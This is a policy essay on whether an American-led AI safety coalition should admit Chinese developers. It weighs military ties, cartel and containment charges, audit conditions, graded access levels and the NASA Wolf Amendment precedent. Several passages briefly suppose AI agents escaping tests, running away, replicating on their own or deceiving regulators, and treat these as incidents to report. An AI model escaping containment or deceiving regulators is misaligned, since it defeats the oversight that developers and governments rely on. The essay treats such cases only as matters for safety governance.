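A coalition could not simply copy the American lists, because diplomacy influences them. Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that a US government panel approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, but that the Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. In February, the Pentagon published a version of its list without two Chinese memory-chip makers, withdrew it the same day, and restored both companies in June, according to Ynetnews' *Pentagon targets Alibaba, Baidu and BYD over alleged China military ties*. The Pentagon's list includes Alibaba but not DeepSeek or Zhipu,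 which doesn't match the seriousness of the public allegations against the three companies.

### American developers also work for the military

All six members of the Frontier Model Forum also have state ties. In mid-2025, the Pentagon awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle have shared a military cloud contract worth up to $9 billion since 2022. Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies in November 2024. The public evidence of military work is much stronger for the Forum's members than for Alibaba or Zhipu, because the Pentagon and the companies announced it themselves.

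This is a good argument for treating the two groups alike. A rule against military suppliers would exclude every current member of the Forum. A customer in Brazil may also see little difference between depending on a company that Beijing can direct and one that Washington can. The June 2026 order that cut foreigners off from an Anthropic model showed how suddenly American policy can affect them. Beijing also restricts named foreign companies, as Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026) describes. A coalition that barred every company on a government's list would therefore have to decide which governments' lists to apply.

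The main argument against treating American and Chinese companies equally is that American companies can challenge their government in court, while Chinese companies cannot count on being able to challenge theirs. American courts have protected even a Chinese company, Alibaba, which sued and persuaded a judge to block part of a Pentagon measure.

American companies have also refused military work. In 2018, after employees protested, Google decided not to renew a contract to analyse drone footage. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. A judge in California sided with Anthropic at a preliminary stage, while an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel measure. Anthropic could refuse and argue its case in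 public, but the government penalised it for doing so.

Press scrutiny helps too. Journalists revealed Google's drone work, and employees could organise against it openly. Reporters in China have much less freedom to investigate a developer's work for the PLA. In both countries, however, the most sensitive contracts are classified, which limits scrutiny.

These differences matter most for confidential information, because a company that cannot refuse its government's demands cannot promise to keep secrets from it. They matter much less when a coalition judges whether a model resists hijacking or helps people make weapons. The coalition can apply the same test and pass mark to Alibaba and Microsoft, even though Microsoft is a Pentagon contractor and the Pentagon distrusts Alibaba.

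### A cartel or a tool of containment

Excluding Chinese developers protects a coalition from the charge that it makes the PLA's suppliers look respectable, but exposes it to the charge that it serves its members' commercial interests. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power, warned against letting AI companies "form a safety cartel". He believes many of the companies' safety concerns are sincere. But cheap open-weight models threaten their business, and they can cite national security to support rules that would also protect their sales.

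Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, called the timing of the American calls for a slowdown "very suspicious", though she also thinks the companies are genuinely worried about safety. A September report from Mozilla put the gap between the leading closed American models and their open-weight competitors at just over four months. OpenAI and Anthropic, normally fierce rivals, had both been warning American policymakers about Chinese open-weight models since at least July.

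Chinese official media focus on containment. China Daily had already compared the American companies' plan to a closed club. In November, Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* accused the United States and its partners of building an "exclusive small circle" in the name of security, and argued that a few countries cannot define AI governance for everyone. It was about the declaration on AI supply chains, not a safety coalition. An industry analyst in Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary* complained that American restrictions increasingly rest on "presumed risks rather than proven violations". That description fits the published grounds for Apex, though governments often restrict exports to prevent violations as well as punish them.

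The Frontier Model Forum can answer part of the cartel charge by pointing to its published guidance and to admission criteria that apply to firms of any nationality. Its director has also asked for clearer antitrust guidance, which would be odd for a group trying to avoid competition authorities. But none of this rules out private coordination, and the published criteria matter less if no Chinese developer could realistically be admitted.

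The containment charge is harder to answer, because some members' leaders, such as Amodei, openly favour chip controls. The companies can reply that these controls and safety work have separate purposes, and that a warning about a biological risk can be true even if it helps an American company. They would be right, but the Indonesian or Brazilian government may still prefer to hear the warning from someone with less to gain.

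Admitting Chinese developers would remove only some of this criticism. Beijing would still object to chip controls and sanctions even if Alibaba joined the Forum, so that part of the criticism is not a cost of exclusion. A Chinese member would mainly help the coalition persuade third countries that its safety standards are not a trade barrier. The size of this benefit is uncertain, but China's own organisation in Shanghai has 29 founding members, which suggests that an alternative has some appeal.

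Chinese membership could even make the cartel problem worse. If American developers agree to delay their models, customers can turn to cheaper Chinese ones, which limits how much the Americans can gain by restricting supply. If all the leading developers in both countries made the same agreement, customers would have no comparable alternative. This would also make the agreement more useful for safety. Competition authorities would therefore have more reason to supervise such a broad coalition and confirm that its members were discussing dangerous capabilities rather than prices.

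### Conditions for admission

To discourage firms from joining only for appearances, a coalition could require members to publish test results and undergo an outside audit, and could reserve the right to expel any member that broke its promises.

Suppose membership improves a firm's image by an amount V. Real compliance costs c, while pretending to comply costs a smaller amount, a. An audit exposes a pretender with probability d, after which the coalition expels it. The firm then loses V and suffers an additional loss F from the bad publicity. Real compliance is the better choice when:

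d × (V + F) > c − a

If V is 10, c is 6, a is 1 and expulsion brings no extra loss, the audit must catch more than half of pretenders. If public expulsion adds a loss of 10, that threshold falls to a quarter. A firm that joins for its image and then complies is not a problem, because the coalition gets the safety work it wanted.

Published test results would improve on current practice, because Chinese developers release so few. The coalition would have to choose the tests, since a firm could otherwise publish only the ones its model passed. Open weights make this condition unusually easy to enforce, because an auditor could repeat the tests on Zhipu's next model, so d could be high. But the auditor could not confirm from the weights alone what data Zhipu had filtered out, or whether its safety staff could actually stop a release.

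Checking those claims would require an audit inside the company. Chinese authorities might not let foreign auditors in, though an auditor from a country such as Singapore might be acceptable to both governments. If Beijing refused every outside auditor, the coalition could reject the firm for failing a condition that also applied to American members. That would be easier to defend than a ban based on nationality.

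Expulsion is the hardest condition to use fairly. If American competitors voted to expel DeepSeek, critics would accuse them of acting as a cartel, whatever DeepSeek had done. Requiring a unanimous vote that included the accused firm would let that firm block its own expulsion. An independent panel that published its reasons would avoid both problems. The coalition should also tie each approval to a particular version of a model, because an expelled developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

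None of these conditions would reveal whether a developer works for the PLA. The coalition could ask all its members to disclose their state shareholders and military contracts, but secrecy laws in both countries would leave gaps. It could more easily state publicly that membership covers testing and safeguards, and is not a judgement about ownership, data protection or military customers. Procurement offices would then have less reason to treat membership as approval on those points.

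The coalition could go further and forbid members to use its name in advertising. A firm interested only in its image would then have less reason to join. But the ban would also reduce V, and with it the penalty for being caught. The coalition would then need better audits, or some other benefit such as early warnings, to make members keep their promises.

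## Comparing exclusion, limited participation and full membership

A safety coalition can admit a Chinese developer to only some of its work. The table lists several degrees of this limited participation in order of access, between no contact and full membership.

### Six levels of access

| Option | What it recovers | What it exposes | Main legal obstacle | Nearest existing arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
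| No contact | Nothing beyond what each side publishes | Nothing new | None | The Frontier Model Forum today |
| Neutral intermediary | Knowledge of what the other side fears and might accept | General opinions and some names | Export rules still cover controlled technology sent through a third party | Concordia AI's briefings and the International Dialogues on AI Safety |
| Common standards | Test results that people can compare | Very little, because the standard is public | The Entity List, softened by the exception for standards work | Huawei's part in writing mobile network standards |
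| Incident notices | Earlier warning of runaway agents and misuse | Details that help an attacker until someone fixes the flaw | China's 48-hour rule and its ban on sending unpublished flaws abroad; US export rules | Microsoft's programme for sharing vulnerabilities |
| Joint testing | Results before release, and practice in running tests | Test questions, tools and perhaps the models | Export controls, classified tests and Chinese limits on foreign access to models | The British and American tests of Kimi K3, without a Chinese partner |
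| Full membership | All of the above, and the threat of expulsion | All of the above, regular contact with staff, and a credential | All of the above, and antitrust law | Huawei's membership of FIRST until 2019 |

An intermediary can carry opinions between organisations that have no official contact. Concordia AI briefed OpenAI, met technology companies in New York and Washington, and appeared at an invitation-only conference in Berkeley, as Maxwell (2026) reported in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area*. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have also produced agreed text. Siddiqui and colleagues note that the scientists' Beijing statement set red lines against AI systems that replicate on their own or deceive regulators. Concordia is not strictly neutral, since it is based in Beijing and subject to Chinese law. An institute in Singapore would be closer to neutral, although Singapore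 belongs to the government network and China does not.

Standards work can even cover security. Bucknall and colleagues point out that countries wrote cryptographic standards together through the International Organization for Standardization while keeping their own secure systems private. American developers and Alibaba could likewise agree on how an auditor should check that a company protects its model weights.

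Joint testing demands much more trust because a partner could compromise both the models and the testing systems, as Bucknall and colleagues warn. One-way testing avoids most of this danger. If Moonshot shared the weights of its next model with British testers a month before publishing them, the testers could run the model on their own computers. Moonshot's engineers would not see the test questions or gain access to an American model. Moonshot would probably want something in return, such as a detailed account of the results.

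### When an option is worth taking

Let B be the benefit to safety if the Chinese firm complies, and p the chance that it does. X is the added exposure, and Y is the legitimacy cost, meaning the harm done by giving a state-linked firm a credential it may not deserve. An option is worth taking when:

pB > X + Y

B and X include only what participation would change. The coalition bears X and Y whether or not the firm complies. For the option to break even, p must be at least (X + Y) / B.

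The values below are invented. They show how the rule works and say nothing about how large the real benefits and risks are.

| Option | B | X | Y | Break-even p | Break-even p if X doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards work | 8 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Incident notices | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Full membership | 25 | 9 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Joint testing | 12 | 6 | 1 | 0.58 | Above 1 |

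With these values, standards work is worth trying even with a firm that has only a one-in-four chance of complying. Joint testing is worth trying only if the firm is more likely than not to comply. If the exposure from joint testing doubles, joint testing is a mistake even with a firm that is certain to comply.

Full membership breaks even at a lower p than joint testing because it combines low-cost benefits with high-cost ones, which makes it look better than it is. Standards work and incident notices together give a benefit of 18 at a cost of 3.5, assuming their benefits don't overlap. Going from there to full membership adds 7 to the benefit and 8.5 to the cost, so the extra step isn't worthwhile at any p. Membership could still be the better choice if the threat of expulsion made the firm more reliable. If it raised p from 0.5 to 0.8, full membership would be worth 8, compared with 5.5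 for standards work and incident notices at p = 0.5.

The option with the lowest break-even point is not always the most valuable. The next table gives the value of each option, pB − X − Y, in three invented situations. In the first two, the firm has an 80% chance of complying (p = 0.8). In the third, the Chinese government withholds its consent, and p falls to 0.5 for standards work, 0.3 for incident notices, and 0.1 for joint testing and full membership. It falls least for standards work because engineers could still apply a published standard.

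| Option | Original values | X doubles | Beijing withholds consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full membership | 8 | −1 | −9.5 |
| Incident notices | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Standards work | 4.9 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| Joint testing | 2.6 | −3.4 | −5.8 |

Full membership is the best single option when the firm is likely to comply, but it ranks third if exposure doubles and last without Beijing's consent. The large losses in the last column assume that the coalition goes ahead and learns only later that Beijing has not consented. If Beijing refused openly, the coalition could withdraw its offer and lose almost nothing, so it should ask for written consent before sharing anything.

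Xi Jinping has given some sign of consent to cooperation in general. He told President Trump at a meeting in Shenzhen on November 19 that the two countries should coordinate more closely against AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). His offer to the US government does not give Alibaba permission to join a private American body, and a trade dispute could end it. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures against new American technology restrictions the same week.

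None of the three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had published a safety framework by about the end of 2025, which gives a rough idea of p. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate a probability from a few cases, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, which gives one in five. At that level, with the invented values, standards work would just pass and incident notices would break even. But three firms are a small sample, and a coalition that carried out audits could reasonably expect better.

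### Firms or states as members

Developers can warn each other faster than governments can, but only a government can bind every developer in its country. Neither the US nor the Chinese government is well prepared to take part, because both have what Asia Society calls an "expertise-authority gap," meaning that the officials who can test models have little power. CAISI has the most testing expertise in the US government but little political protection. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its evaluations, though its findings on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 appeared in July.

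Asia Society expects a layered arrangement to develop over one or two years. Diplomats and security officials would oversee expert bodies that discuss testing, and the American and Chinese governments would begin with a few dangers that both already recognise. It suggests chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks may be the easiest starting point, since neither government wants weapons knowledge to reach third parties. Cyber risks are more awkward because Washington accuses Beijing of hacking American infrastructure.

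The work divides fairly naturally between governments and developers. Governments are better suited to membership for crisis notices and any promise to slow down. The September agreement on an incident channel also included faster work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026), so the two governments seem to treat these as related problems. Work on test methods fits developers better, since officials would mostly have to delegate it to them anyway.

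Limited participants and full members both need practice. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking" before an emergency. An incident line that nobody has used is likely to fail for ordinary reasons, such as the person who answers having no authority to reply.

### Separate channels inside one body

A coalition can offer limited participation without founding a new organisation for each activity. The Frontier Model Forum already runs its exchange on distillation with only three of its six members. Each activity would need a separate channel with its own member list, records and, most importantly, people. For example, Zhipu's representative on the standards group would have no login for the incident channel, and American members would send different staff to each.

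Keeping documents separate is not enough, because an engineer who reads about an unfixed flaw one day and discusses test design with Alibaba the next can reveal the flaw with a careless question. Assigning different staff to each channel would reduce this risk, but it is expensive, especially for a small developer. A small secretariat with access to every channel could decide when information in one channel warrants warning a firm that is not in it. It could also send each recipient a slightly different version of a sensitive notice, so that a leaked copy would show which recipient it came from.

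The coalition can sort notices in the incident channel by what they contain. A report of an agent's escape from a test and how its developer contained it could go to every participant at once, while a report of an unfixed flaw could go only to the firms that have to fix it. The coalition should write these categories down beforehand, because there won't be time to negotiate them during an emergency.

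Separate channels also make it easier to punish a firm. An independent panel could suspend DeepSeek from incident notices while letting it continue with standards work. Members would probably find that easier to accept than expulsion, so the threat would be more believable. But a suspended firm would keep the information it had already received. A coalition should therefore start by sharing information that soon goes out of date, such as lists of stolen accounts, and wait for a record of good conduct before sharing information that can stay sensitive for years, such as biological test questions.

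Even an expelled firm should keep an emergency contact with the coalition, to avoid the difficulty that FIRST's members faced after Huawei's suspension. The coalition can make the emergency telephone number, and the duty to answer it, independent of membership.

### Whether partial access weakens the incentive to join fully

A firm that gets the useful parts of membership with few obligations has less reason to accept audits. Suppose full membership is worth 10 to a Chinese developer and its obligations offset 6 of that value, for a net gain of 4. If the coalition gives notices to non-members, the developer still does better by joining when those notices are worth 3, but does better by staying out when they are worth 5.

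The coalition can attach an obligation to each level of access. Suppose a firm may receive notices only if it reports its own incidents, and reporting lowers its payoff by 2. The notices are worth 5, so its net gain is only 3, and full membership is attractive again. The reports would also give members information they currently lack about Chinese incidents. China's vulnerability rules would limit what the firm could report about software flaws, but apparently not about an agent that misbehaved in a test.

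Some benefits are too dangerous to withhold in bargaining. If the members withheld a warning about biological misuse to make DeepSeek accept an audit, they would endanger themselves and everyone else. They can bargain more safely with benefits that mainly help DeepSeek, such as a vote on new standards or the right to call itself a member.

### NASA and China since 2011

The United States has tried exclusion by law in another field. Since 2011, the Wolf Amendment, which Congress has renewed every year, has restricted cooperation between China and two agencies, NASA and the White House science office. It forbids them from spending money to "participate, collaborate, or coordinate bilaterally in any way" with China or a Chinese-owned company, as quoted in Payload's *A Debate on the Wolf Amendment*, or to host official Chinese visitors.

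The law has exceptions. The ban does not cover multilateral work, and Congress can authorise a particular project. NASA can also go ahead if officials certify, with the FBI's involvement, that an activity poses no risk to national security. NASA used this route in 2019, when its lunar orbiter observed the landing site of China's Chang'e 4 mission on the far side of the Moon.

NASA has had fewer than 50 certifications, or about three a year, including those for conferences and meetings, according to *Research Security for America's Future in Space*. The two space agencies have still cooperated occasionally, as in the Chang'e 4 observations, so Payload slightly overstates the law's effect when it says that the law has in practice stopped all talk of cooperation between them. In 2021 the agencies also exchanged data on their spacecraft around Mars to lower the risk of a collision. In 2025 a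 NASA official said that China had, for the first time, contacted NASA about a possible collision between satellites and offered to move its own.

These exchanges are the closest equivalent in space to incident notices. They were narrow, both sides clearly benefited, and neither had to reveal how its spacecraft worked. They suggest that warnings can continue under a strict ban, though a coalition should not count on officials to arrange each one in time.

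The Wolf Amendment's distinction between bilateral and multilateral work has produced some strange results. Under Caltech's *Wolf Amendment For NASA Funding and Work With JPL*, a meeting with Chinese visitors is bilateral, and so forbidden, if nobody from a third country's institutions takes part. NASA money can pay for a trip to a multilateral conference in China, but the traveller may not discuss bilateral collaboration there. Northwestern University's *NASA compliance updates* counts Chinese universities as Chinese-owned companies and treats a paper with only American and Chinese authors as bilateral. Adding a Canadian co-author could apparently change the paper's legal status even if its content stayed the same.

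A coalition should set its own limits on Chinese participation by subject. Revealing a flaw in an American model to Chinese developers is just as dangerous when participants from other countries are present.

The ban has also been hard to enforce. *Research Security for America's Future in Space* (2026), by the House Select Committee on China, identified hundreds of NASA-supported publications that may have broken the law. In December 2024 the University of Delaware settled a civil case over its failure to disclose a professor's ties to the Chinese government on a NASA grant. The committee says the professor, who worked on satellite radar, was also the scientific lead of a project to build a Chinese radar satellite. But a joint paper does not prove a violation, and the committee acknowledges that some of the more than 2,000 publications it started with only used NASA's public data.

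Supporters say the law keeps American technology and know-how from a space programme with close military ties, but nobody has measured how much it has kept back. The committee found that researchers often ignored the ban, so it cannot have prevented everything it was meant to, which makes its effect harder to judge. China has since built a space station and brought back rocks from the far side of the Moon. This does not prove that the ban failed, because China might have done both sooner with American help.

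The costs are a little easier to see. In 2013, NASA officials barred Chinese nationals from a conference on planets outside the solar system, and several American astronomers boycotted it. Frank Wolf objected that his law did not cover a multilateral meeting, and NASA reversed the decision. When China offered to share its samples from the far side of the Moon in 2024, American scientists faced a certification process that researchers elsewhere did not. Makena Young of the Center for Strategic and International Studies argued in 2019 that the law had led China to develop an independent space programme faster, though China had strong reasons of its own to want one.

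People tend to apply vague bans too widely, as the 2013 mistake illustrates, and universities may now be doing so again. Research & Development World reports that NASA has told some grant holders they could face lawsuits for misusing government money. It also reports that the law did not previously apply to Chinese nationals who weren't representing their government, but that universities such as Northwestern now warn researchers about anyone with connections to a Chinese institution.

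Medical research offers better evidence of this effect. In 2018 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, began to investigate scientists' ties to China. Stanford SCCEI's *What Is the Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science?* reports that citations of American papers with Chinese collaborators then fell sharply relative to citations of papers with other foreign collaborators. Some scientists moved to different topics. The comparison is loose, because the investigations threatened careers in a way that a coalition's membership rules would not. Still, AI developers who already hesitate over what export law lets them say would probably avoid some harmless conversations too.

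Congress may tighten the ban on space cooperation. The House of Representatives' *Frank Wolf Space Security Act* (2025), a bill from Representative Webster of Florida, would extend the ban to the National Space Council and put it in a separate law, so it would no longer need yearly renewal. PolicyRisk's *Frank Wolf Space Security Act* says the bill would keep narrow exceptions, with certification and FBI consultation. Judging by past practice, agencies would seldom use them. A coalition that wants limited participation to work should approve whole categories of exchange in advance and review them once a year.

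### The case for full exclusion

Defenders of the Wolf Amendment make the most developed arguments for exclusion. Their subject is space, but much of their reasoning also applies to AI. In the debate reported by Payload, Dean Cheng of the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies argued that Cold War cooperation is a poor precedent because China does not value transparency the way the Soviet Union did. He said the Chinese military is involved even in civilian space work, including at leading universities. He also asked whether anyone would take their own laptop or phone to a meeting in China.

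John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, takes the same view. His committee argues that contact prevents misunderstandings only if both sides are open, and that China restricts access to its own programme while it learns from Western research. Moolenaar has since turned to AI. Maxwell reports that he and another Republican, Andrew Garbarino, have begun investigating American companies' use of Chinese models.

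For a safety coalition, the argument is that the distillation accusations make p low and Beijing's power over Chinese companies makes X high. Complicated limits on access would fail as NASA's did, because busy researchers ignore them and nobody checks compliance. A flat ban is at least easy to understand. The coalition would still keep most of its influence by publishing its standards, and governments could handle emergencies.

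This argument is persuasive against joint testing and full membership, where a firm that breaks its word can do real damage, but much less so against standards work, which ends in a public document. The enforcement record is also a problem for supporters of a flat ban, because the Wolf Amendment was already close to one for bilateral work. In 2014, Cheng himself suggested that the two countries could share data they had already collected, such as measurements of conditions on the Moon, and that this might lower the barriers to further exchange.

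### The case for wider inclusion

Dan Hart of the Atlantic Council, who argued against Cheng, thinks the Wolf Amendment duplicates other protections. He says American arms-export rules already cover the dangerous transfers, so the amendment mostly blocks harmless ones. He also argues that it rules out gradual cooperation, because even a small project now requires a major change of policy. Export controls similarly restrict dangerous transfers in AI, so a coalition that bans Chinese members from everything adds little protection where those controls already apply. It also loses the chance to use small projects to find out whether a firm keeps its promises.

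The best-known advocates of broader cooperation on AI are heads of American companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the UN Security Council on September 23, 2026 that "no nation can manage this alone" (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). He proposed starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then develop ways to verify each other's promises and set up a global alert system. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents.

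At the same meeting, Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argued instead that the concentration of AI in a few companies and countries is a bigger risk than powerful AI itself, and that open models keep everyone safer. Pakistan, a founding member of China's AI organisation in Shanghai, warned that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". On this view, a coalition of a few rich American companies lacks the standing to set rules for others, and including Chinese members would help to give it that standing.

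The argument for inclusion is strongest when the harm crosses borders and the information is easy to share, as with a report of an escaped agent. It also addresses the worry about p, because nobody will learn how reliable Chinese developers are without giving them something small to do. The argument is weaker on how small steps would lead to large ones. Kyle Chan of Brookings told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

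Amodei and Altman asked for a weapons ban, verification and an alert system. All three need the Chinese government's agreement, which Washington could seek while DeepSeek and Alibaba remained outside the Frontier Model Forum and every other American industry body. Hart's gradual approach would do more for the companies, since a firm like Zhipu could start in the standards group and earn access to incident notices by reporting its own incidents.
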